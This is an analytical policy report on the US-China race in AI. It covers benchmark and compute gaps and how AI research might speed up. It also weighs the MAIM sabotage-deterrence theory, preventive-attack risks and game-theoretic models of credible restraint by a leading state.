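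| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 53.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.4% |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Fable 5.2 also passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance.

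These leads are small. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the top score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress.

The order of the countries has been much steadier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag across dozens of tests at six and a half months, or about eight points on Epoch's index.

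A government can be much surer that its country will win than any one company can be that it will win itself. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of Chinese ones. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning and its three leading developers were equally strong, each would have only a 30% chance. The Chinese government could be nearly certain of losing to the United States while every American company still felt pressure to cut corners.

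### How far behind China is

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A month later, the gap looked far wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. The change was partly due to tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added to the index, on which Chinese models did worse.

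The engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this problem by using a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index. On that version the same two models score 368 and 337, a gap of only 8%. A percentage gap depends on how the index spaces its points, so it is a poor guide to who is winning.

Raschka measures the gap in time instead. He studies open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run them. For each one, he looks for the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese account of his work, the lag at release has mostly been two to six months. It was 95 days for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an average of a little under four months.

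This lag is smaller than the one between the countries partly because Raschka measures it on the day of release, when a model is closest to the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, but 93 days behind by 3 December. The two lags also cover different models, since Ergo is American and not every Chinese company publishes its models' weights. The lag also depends on the skill being measured. Alexander Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

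The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

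China is also far behind in making chips. AI chips need very fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026. It projects that this lead will fall to 11 times in 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory is expected to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of around 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The gap between the countries is smaller because China also uses American chips.

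Chinese developers have stayed close by using chips efficiently and by renting them abroad. Many people believe they also rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), though several leading Chinese companies deny it. Distillation would help them keep up with the leaders, but it would not by itself put them ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen the lag to about nine months.

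### What the measurements miss

Kreps's point that AI is harder to count than missiles applies even to models that anyone can use. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Two models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours might be hard to tell apart on this test.

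Harder tests can help for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test developed with METR in which a model can work for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. The best score in July was 56%.

A model's score can also depend heavily on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software. On the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of its work. The ARC Prize Foundation published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). MindStudio, an AI software vendor, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared the higher score with scores that older models got under less favourable conditions. Similar differences in test conditions could easily distort a comparison between American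 and Chinese models.

High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

The most capable systems may not appear in public rankings. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. It offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and Anthropic similarly restricts Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, so Washington can study China's AI more easily than Beijing can study America's. China, which is behind, therefore has less information about the size of the gap.

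Estimates of computing power are uncertain for different reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. This may differ from the estimate of 16 to one because of what each estimate counted as well as new construction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses advanced chips unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

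### How a small lead could grow

Even a perfect measurement of today's lead could be a poor guide to the outcome if AI systems began to speed up AI research. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind, and each one's progress becomes s times as fast once it reaches a certain point. When the follower reaches that point, the leader is ahead by s × L months of progress at today's pace.

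If s is 10, a lag of six and a half months would equal 65 months of progress at today's pace, or more than five years. A seven-week lead between companies would equal about 16 months. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. That would be a tenfold speed-up in technology generally, and the speed-up in AI research that preceded it might be larger or smaller.

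The follower would still reach each stage only six and a half months after the leader. The lead would become decisive only if the leader used its advantage within that time or the lag grew. Greater computing power could make the lag grow, because a country with 16 times as much as its rival could run about 16 times as many copies of an equally efficient AI researcher. If three American companies split that power equally, each would still have about five times as much as all of China. But if the improvements ran out after a few months, the follower could catch up.

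Evidence from September 2026 suggests that AI is doing much more of the research but has not clearly sped up overall progress. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

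Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were starting to improve their successors "across the industry". In October, Edelman and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. But this measures the researchers' use of AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. The top score on Epoch's index, which is closer to a measure of results, had risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024. The index could miss an early acceleration, because companies may not have released the resulting models.

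### From a lead in AI to power

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no one can justifiably be confident of winning. One reason is that AI research may change direction. New methods can reduce the need for computing power, America's clearest advantage. Automated research would make experiments cheaper, and so make such surprises more likely.

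A state also cannot be sure what its rival knows. In 2023, American investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. A rival may similarly already know about a lead that a government believes is secret. Drexler adds that internal secrecy can keep a government's own analysts from knowing what their side has learned.

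Drexler mainly argues that even a real lead in AI may not bring power. Systems that do well in controlled tests can fail badly against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. He cites tanks, machine guns, radar and small drones as examples of military technologies that performed unexpectedly in war. A rival's countermeasures would make the result even harder to predict. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise describes how AGI might cause either superpower to gain or lose influence.

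The best reply is that this uncertainty might not last. Countermeasures matter most between opponents with similar technology, and an intelligence explosion could leave one side years ahead and able to field new weapons much faster than its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. However, the conquistadors' success depended on local allies and disease as well as better weapons.

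People have predicted an insurmountable lead before. The same paper quotes a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Several companies were still overtaking one another at the end of 2026, but the prediction also concerned later generations of models, so it is too early to call it wrong.

Drexler accepts that one side could eventually gain a large enough lead to dominate, and that both sides might see this coming. He thinks this prospect could provoke an extreme response from the losing side. His argument is therefore strongest when applied to the present. It is reasonable to expect the United States to stay ahead in AI for the next year, but much harder to be confident that its lead will ever be decisive.

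### What leaders believe

Leaders' beliefs about the race may differ from the measurements. In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, according to Rendall and colleagues, insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, also put the United States ahead, but by only six to nine months, and concluded that "every month counts".

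Amodei treats the lead as time that democracies can use to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more than their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. She argues that fear of China has persisted, even though tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, because people look for hidden advantages elsewhere.

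Electricity is one such supposed advantage. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out that it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI computing. Talent is another, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian asks whether these advantages would matter during a short slowdown, so she may underestimate how much they could matter over a decade.

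American policy has not always matched the talk of a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first to build superintelligence would dominate the world would have little reason to sell chips to its main rival. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about Chinese competition comes from the technology industry, which may gain from exaggerating the threat.

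It is less clear whether Beijing sees a race to superintelligence at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that American-linked actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the story to 2021 and 2022, when American concern about the misuse of advanced AI began to focus on China. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* described more cautious views within China's industry about its chances of pulling ahead.

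Some evidence points the other way, since the head of Alibaba has said that AGI is now his company's primary objective. But a company's goal is not government policy, in China or the United States. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, the American name for the talks included "Super Intelligence", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because a government that feared losing might hide that fear to avoid alarming its own people or revealing that it was considering an attack. Beijing's view could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it that it has to.

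## What would a losing state do?

A state that expects its rival to win the race for AI has seven broad choices: try to catch up, steal the leader's work, sabotage it, strike openly, threaten an attack, bargain, or yield. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies such responses and focuses on preventive action against a rival's AI development. Which choice looks best depends on each one's downsides and chance of success, and on what the losing government believes about the race.

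### Comparing the choices

| Choice | Main cost | Chance of success | Belief that makes it attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Money, chips and, in a hurry, safety | Good if progress is slow, poor if the leader's AI speeds up its own research | The lead will not become decisive soon |
| Steal | Low, since states already spy on each other | Good while the leader's security is weak, but the thief still needs chips | The model matters more than the hardware |
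| Sabotage | Low at first, with a risk of retaliation | Fair for a delay, poor for a lasting stop | A few months could decide the race |
| Strike | Possibly a nuclear war | Poor against a leader with many sites that can rebuild | Losing would mean losing everything, and soon |
| Threaten | Small if the leader gives way, large if it does not | Depends on whether the leader believes the threat | The leader would rather slow down than fight |
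| Bargain | Limits on one's own AI development | Depends on inspection and on promises that hold | Both sides could lose, for example to an AI that nobody controls |
| Yield | Whatever the winner decides to take | Avoids a war over the race, but guarantees nothing afterwards | The winner will show restraint, or its lead will fade |

The chances in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has tried most of these things against a leading AI developer.

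A government can combine several options, and it would probably start with the least risky. States already hack each other routinely, as IAPS notes, while an open strike on a civilian AI project would be a sharp break from their current behavior. If a trailing state can still steal trained models late in an intelligence explosion, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. But China has so few chips that it might fall behind even with the same models. Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage.

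In the bargaining example, the risk that B would accept depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose B has a 10% chance of winning a future worth 900, and a covert operation that costs 5 would on average raise that chance to 20%. The operation is worth 85 to B. If it might also set off a nuclear exchange in which B would lose 4,000, B would go ahead only if it thought that risk was below about 2%. Now suppose B believes that its survival is at stake and values the future at 9,000. It would then accept a risk of up to about 22%, even though the operation is no more likely to work.

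### A threat to disable AI projects

The best-known theory of how a losing state would behave is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They claim that if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that if every state expects this, none will dare to make the bid. Sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical damage. IAPS points out that they claim both that the great powers are already in this situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

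The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In Mazarr's view, this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in an essay that mutual sabotage probably would not work. That month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best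 Option*. Delaney later drew on all of these in his paper for IAPS, which presents the objections alongside the replies and adds some of his own.

For the threat to work, a rival must see the leader's progress, recognise when it has become dangerous, be able to sabotage it, and be willing to risk the consequences. In the game based on Debs and Monteiro, the builder gave up its programme once the chance that the watcher would find and destroy it reached 43%. If each of the four conditions is 80% likely to hold, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41%, so the builder would go ahead. If the programme also earned the large commercial profits in that example, the builder would give up only if that chance reached 81%, which would require each condition to hold about 95% of the time.

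### Seeing progress in time

IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely. China is good at espionage, and American companies' security is probably too weak to keep it out. But predicting the consequences of an AI system is harder than finding out what a laboratory has built. Influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could monitor the right companies and still not recognise the danger.

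Progress also has to be neither too fast nor too slow. A very sudden leap might leave China no time to respond. If progress is slow enough, China can keep up, and the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and act.

A leader has to leave its projects partly open to spies if its rivals are to see them. IAPS therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want data centres to have the highest level of security. A rival that can see inside a project and disrupt it with a cyberattack has less need of missiles. But the same weak security would help criminals and terrorists steal a dangerous model, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful AI out of terrorists' hands.

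### Recognising the moment

An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The red line usually proposed is the point at which AI systems begin to improve their successors with little human help. The share of Anthropic's research led by its own models rose steeply during 2026, but at no point was the figure an obvious reason to start a war. A leader can also advance in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

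Defenders of MAIM reply that an unclear line can still deter. IAPS gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft or drones, but still acts more cautiously than it would if it were sure that nobody would shoot. A rival could also show its limits by starting with small attacks and escalating if the leader ignored them.

That is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs a precise line, but it does less to remove the danger of a mistake. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would study the other's AI with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could create a hair-trigger balance. A government that misjudges an AI project might start a war over a commercial product, a worse outcome than the serious incident caused by a pilot who misjudges an intruding aircraft. Governments could make the line clearer by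 placing it earlier and tying it to something inspectors can count, such as the computing power used for training, but they would then have to restrict a good deal of AI work that threatens nobody.

### Doing enough damage

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. IAPS counters that computing power is still highly concentrated and fairly easy to damage. Both could be right if they are considering different aims. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's AI industry, but might need to disable only a few to delay the project closest to superintelligence.

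Even a short delay could help China a great deal. IAPS counts sabotage as significant if it sets American AI back by at least six months. A six-month setback would almost cancel China's lag, which 80,000 Hours estimated at six and a half months. The United States would still have far more computing power, so it might soon pull ahead again. It could also move its work underground or spread it across many sites. Either would take time and money, so even a successful defence might give China part of the delay it wanted.

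Sabotage might also work by undermining trust. If a rival claimed to have tampered with an American model, the US military might be reluctant to rely on it, even if the claim were false. Such claims are easy to make, so the United States would probably learn to discount any made without evidence.

Mazarr also objects that a state could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it and then be able to block an attack, so the threat of attack would fail when a rival needed it most. A rival that foresaw this would want to act early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

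### Stopping short of war

Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, an attack on it may seem more serious to the victim than the attacker intended. IAPS suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. A rival that began with cyberattacks would also leave time for negotiation.

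The leader then has to give way. Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns. This would reduce the usual problem with compellence, since the United States would not appear to be obeying China. But Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Some American leaders might also refuse to back down because it would look weak.

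China would have a better chance if it offered to limit its own AI development in return. A state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself would invite retaliation.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This supports the claim that rational rivals could end up sabotaging each other, but not the claim that sabotage would leave them better off, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with an outcome that neither wants.

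### One estimate of the odds

IAPS reduces MAIM to three premises and gives a probability for each:

1. China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. "Disempowered" here means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power.

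If the first two premises hold and the third does not, China has seriously damaged American AI and the United States has refused to give way. By Delaney's numbers, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. So for every three futures in which sabotage restrains the United States, there are two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side has backed out of.

Delaney defends the second premise by arguing that the Chinese government would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, since the US government has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests. He notes, however, that a United States with a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because subduing it would use resources that could be more useful elsewhere or would still put some American cities at risk.

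The second premise is true only if attacks delay American AI by six months or more. If China's threat convinced the United States not to make a bid for dominance, there would be no attack, and the premise would be false even though deterrence had worked. His estimate is therefore better suited to predicting sabotage than deterrence.

The first premise may be the most doubtful of the three. Delaney's first reason for it is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small American lead into a decisive one, but he accepts that China might find predictions about superintelligence too futuristic to act on. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official opinion agree that experts there do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. These experts think applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Putting the first premise at 30% for this reason would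 reduce the combined probability to about 11%.

### Would it come to an attack?

Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war over AGI to be unlikely. They started from the politics rather than the technology, asking what would follow if rapid progress continued. They identified the variables that usually create pressure for preventive war and considered three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to an attack. The retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the term "preventive military action", which is broader and could include a single strike.

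The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarizes RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". It describes this as a trap for people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change may make leaders take its dangers more seriously but may also give them more reason to attack. In the bargaining models, though, leaders who believe in powerful AI have reason to attack only if they also think an attack could prevent the power shift without unacceptable losses.

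Rendall and colleagues share many of these doubts about preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A state may also be unable to eliminate a rival's programme. Citing Burdette and Demelash, as well as Wildeford and Delaney, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

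Even so, they think a state might risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage. An attack would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The comparison supports them only in part, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and settled the crisis with a deal. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas an outside observer might not be able to tell an intelligence explosion from unusually heavy use of a data centre.

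Rendall and colleagues' argument is a problem for MAIM, which needs rivals to be able to see dangerous progress. If the argument is right, clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would also make a government most willing to go to war. Being able to see the leader's progress would then protect the peace only if the leader stopped before such evidence appeared.

These writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Delaney's assessment includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other, while Burdette and Demelash assess preventive war. Someone could reasonably expect a lot of sabotage and still think war unlikely.

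An attack on data centres might also come during a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. IAPS observes that an attack on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities also happened during existing wars.

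The United States could also be the state that expects to lose. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. He said at an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

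Stokes proposes plans for an emergency and does not predict that it will happen. But his scenario closely matches the most dangerous case in the bargaining example, in which a state is militarily strong but about to lose the race. Planning for it could also make the intelligence that Stokes wants harder to collect, because Beijing might hide its most advanced work or build it into military bases if it learned that Washington was preparing to attack Chinese data centres.

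Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a role-playing game about the AI race in which some teams play governments. The game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said that this concern had grown over time. These are observations made while running the game, and players know that very powerful AI is likely to arrive before the game ends, so the finding can't be used to estimate how often real governments would choose military action.

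### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, considers denial, punishment and inducement as ways to avert an attack. Inducement means giving the rival something to gain from peace.

Denial, punishment and inducement each work best against a different kind of rival. Denial can stop a government that is desperate but still calculates its chances. In the bargaining example, B preferred even certain defeat in the race to a war that it had only a 10% chance of winning. Punishment works on a state with something left to lose, so it is weakest against one that believes it is about to lose everything. Inducement addresses the fear itself, but the rival has to trust the leader's commitment to continue the benefits after the race is over.

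In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger propose a strategy based largely on denial. They take the idea from the Cold War. A state whose nuclear force can "ride out" an attack does not have to launch at the first warning. They want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

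Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", relies on similar measures. He recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, adding spare capacity, and protecting society as a whole much better. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, the strongest motive for preventive attack may never appear. If one side suddenly pulls ahead, resilience would still make an attack on its data centres less useful, but would do little to reassure the side that had fallen behind.

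This advice is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that no state dares to race, while RAND's advice is meant to help projects survive an attack so that no state has a reason to launch one. If the leader hardens its projects, a frightened rival loses its milder options first. It may no longer be able to steal a model or interrupt its training, which would leave it with a large attack or none. The new defences would also take time to build, and a rival that saw its last chance for effective sabotage passing might act before they were ready, just as a declining state might start a preventive war.

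Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, which is ahead, but much of their strategy would also suit a state that is behind. If the Chinese government were confident that its power grid, military communications and nuclear forces could withstand anything American AI might do, it would have less reason to attack. By that logic, the leader should welcome some of its rival's defensive preparations, even though they make its own lead less valuable.

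### When the leader is a company

A company that led the race would have no army or nuclear weapons and would depend on its government for protection. A foreign state that wanted to stop it could pressure that government instead of attacking the company. IAPS treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that private companies make many of the important decisions about American AI. It expects the government to become more involved if China begins sabotage.

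MAIM depends on conditions that are hard to meet between states but much easier to meet within one. A government can send inspectors into a company's offices and set a limit in law. It can enforce the limit through the courts, or by cutting off chips and electricity, and the company cannot respond by going to war. The government can also act early on weak evidence and reverse the decision later. If inspectors wrongly halt a project for a month, the company loses money, but there has been no military attack.

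But the government may not want to intervene. It may regard the company's lead as its own, or need the company's models for national defence. It may also find out too late to act. In the game that Axios describes, technology companies usually ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. So a government that relied on the company's own reports could be nearly as poorly informed as a foreign government.

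If the company gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could overrule its own government along with its other rivals. The government would then face the losing state's choice between acting early, when the danger was uncertain, and waiting until it might no longer be able to enforce its orders. The company's promises would be no more binding than a state's, because it could ignore the courts meant to enforce them. But if the government acted early and was wrong about the danger, it would do far less harm than a war would.

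Competing companies have their own versions of the seven choices. They can hire the leader's staff, copy its methods, merge with each other or leave the field. They can also ask the government to regulate the leader, so a company that has fallen behind has a commercial reason to warn about the dangers of AI. The warning may still be correct, so officials would have to judge the evidence separately from the motive. Yielding is easier for a company than for a state, since many companies make good money without leading their market.

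A foreign rival might find it hard to tell whether a government had intervened to halt the company's most dangerous work or to take that work over. Halting it would make the rival safer, while a takeover would turn a private lead into a state's lead and give the rival more to fear. In either case, the rival's spies might first report that government officials had moved into the data centre.

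## Can a likely winner convince others that it will not use its advantage against them?

A likely winner can make a preventive attack less useful by dispersing its data centres and hardening its networks. It can also try to remove the reason for an attack by showing restraint, and Patell and Guest study how the United States might do this. This is difficult because a promise made during the race has to hold after the winner no longer needs anyone's trust, which is known as the commitment problem.

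One argument is that restraint is in the likely winner's own interest. A war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm even if it won. At some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though other designs would have given it a better chance of winning a war.

### A promise before the race ends

Fearon built a model of threats in which a state tries to prove that it will fight. Patell and Guest adapt it to study a state that wants to prove it will hold back.

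1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting its rival, while an aggressive one would gain D.
2. The leader sends a signal, such as a payment or a public promise, with a cost of m.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the race.
4. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs the rival V, which is more than c. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

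The rival would attack a leader it knew to be aggressive and leave a restrained one alone, so a restrained leader wants to show that it is restrained. Suppose it tries to do this by spending a large sum up front. Let c, the leader's loss if it is attacked, be 20, and let D, an aggressive leader's later gain from using its advantage, be 100. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because avoiding the attack saves it 20 and lets it gain 100 later. An aggressive leader will therefore match any sum a restrained one is willing to spend, and the rival can't use the spending to tell them apart.

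Spending is better at making threats credible than promises of restraint. A country that mobilises its troops in a crisis shows that it cares about the outcome, because one that cared less would not bother. But a leader that falsely promises restraint has more to gain from being believed than an honest one, so it would be willing to spend too. Spreading the payments over many years does not help, because an aggressive leader would owe the same instalments whether or not it exploited its rival.

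### Penalties for breaking a promise

A penalty is different from a payment because the leader loses m only if it exploits its rival. With D at 100, a penalty of 90 fails, since an aggressive leader would still come out 10 ahead. A penalty of 100 or more makes exploitation pointless. The condition is

m ≥ D

Both kinds of leader then accept the penalty and neither exploits the rival, so the rival no longer needs to find out which kind it faces.

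A penalty can also reveal the leader's type, but only in the unusual case where an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused and risk letting its rivals catch up. Such a leader would refuse a penalty of at least D + c, or 120 here. The rival would then know that the leader was aggressive and attack. A penalty that reveals the leader's type therefore prevents war only if the leader is restrained, whereas one that just makes exploitation unprofitable prevents war with both types.

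Breaking a promise usually damages one's reputation, but that penalty is probably too small to deter a likely winner. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries would have little power to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling the world by force, but they doubt it would be enough to make a promise credible.

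### Leaders who change

A promise may also fail because the leader's intentions change. An election can bring in a more aggressive president, or the approach of overwhelming power can change the one already in office. Let p be the probability that the leader will exploit its advantage when the time comes. If the rival waits, it expects to lose pV. If it attacks, it loses c. It holds back only if

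pV ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V

The paper's derivation is imprecise because it starts from the case in which the penalty is at least as large as the gains from dominance, where even a leader that turned aggressive would lose by exploiting its rival. The threshold applies if the gains can grow beyond the penalty, for instance because a new president values dominance more than anyone expected. The formula also covers a leader that has given no guarantee, with p as the chance that it is aggressive.

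Patell and Guest discuss a rival's doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible and who will get it, but in their game both are settled. The example below adds those doubts to the game. It assumes V is ten times c, so the rival attacks if it thinks the risk of being exploited is above 10%. The numbers are illustrative, and each belief is conditional on the ones before it.

| An advantage is possible | The leader will get it | The leader would abuse it | Risk of being exploited | Does the rival attack? |
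|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | No |
| 50% | 100% | 30% | 15% | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% | No |

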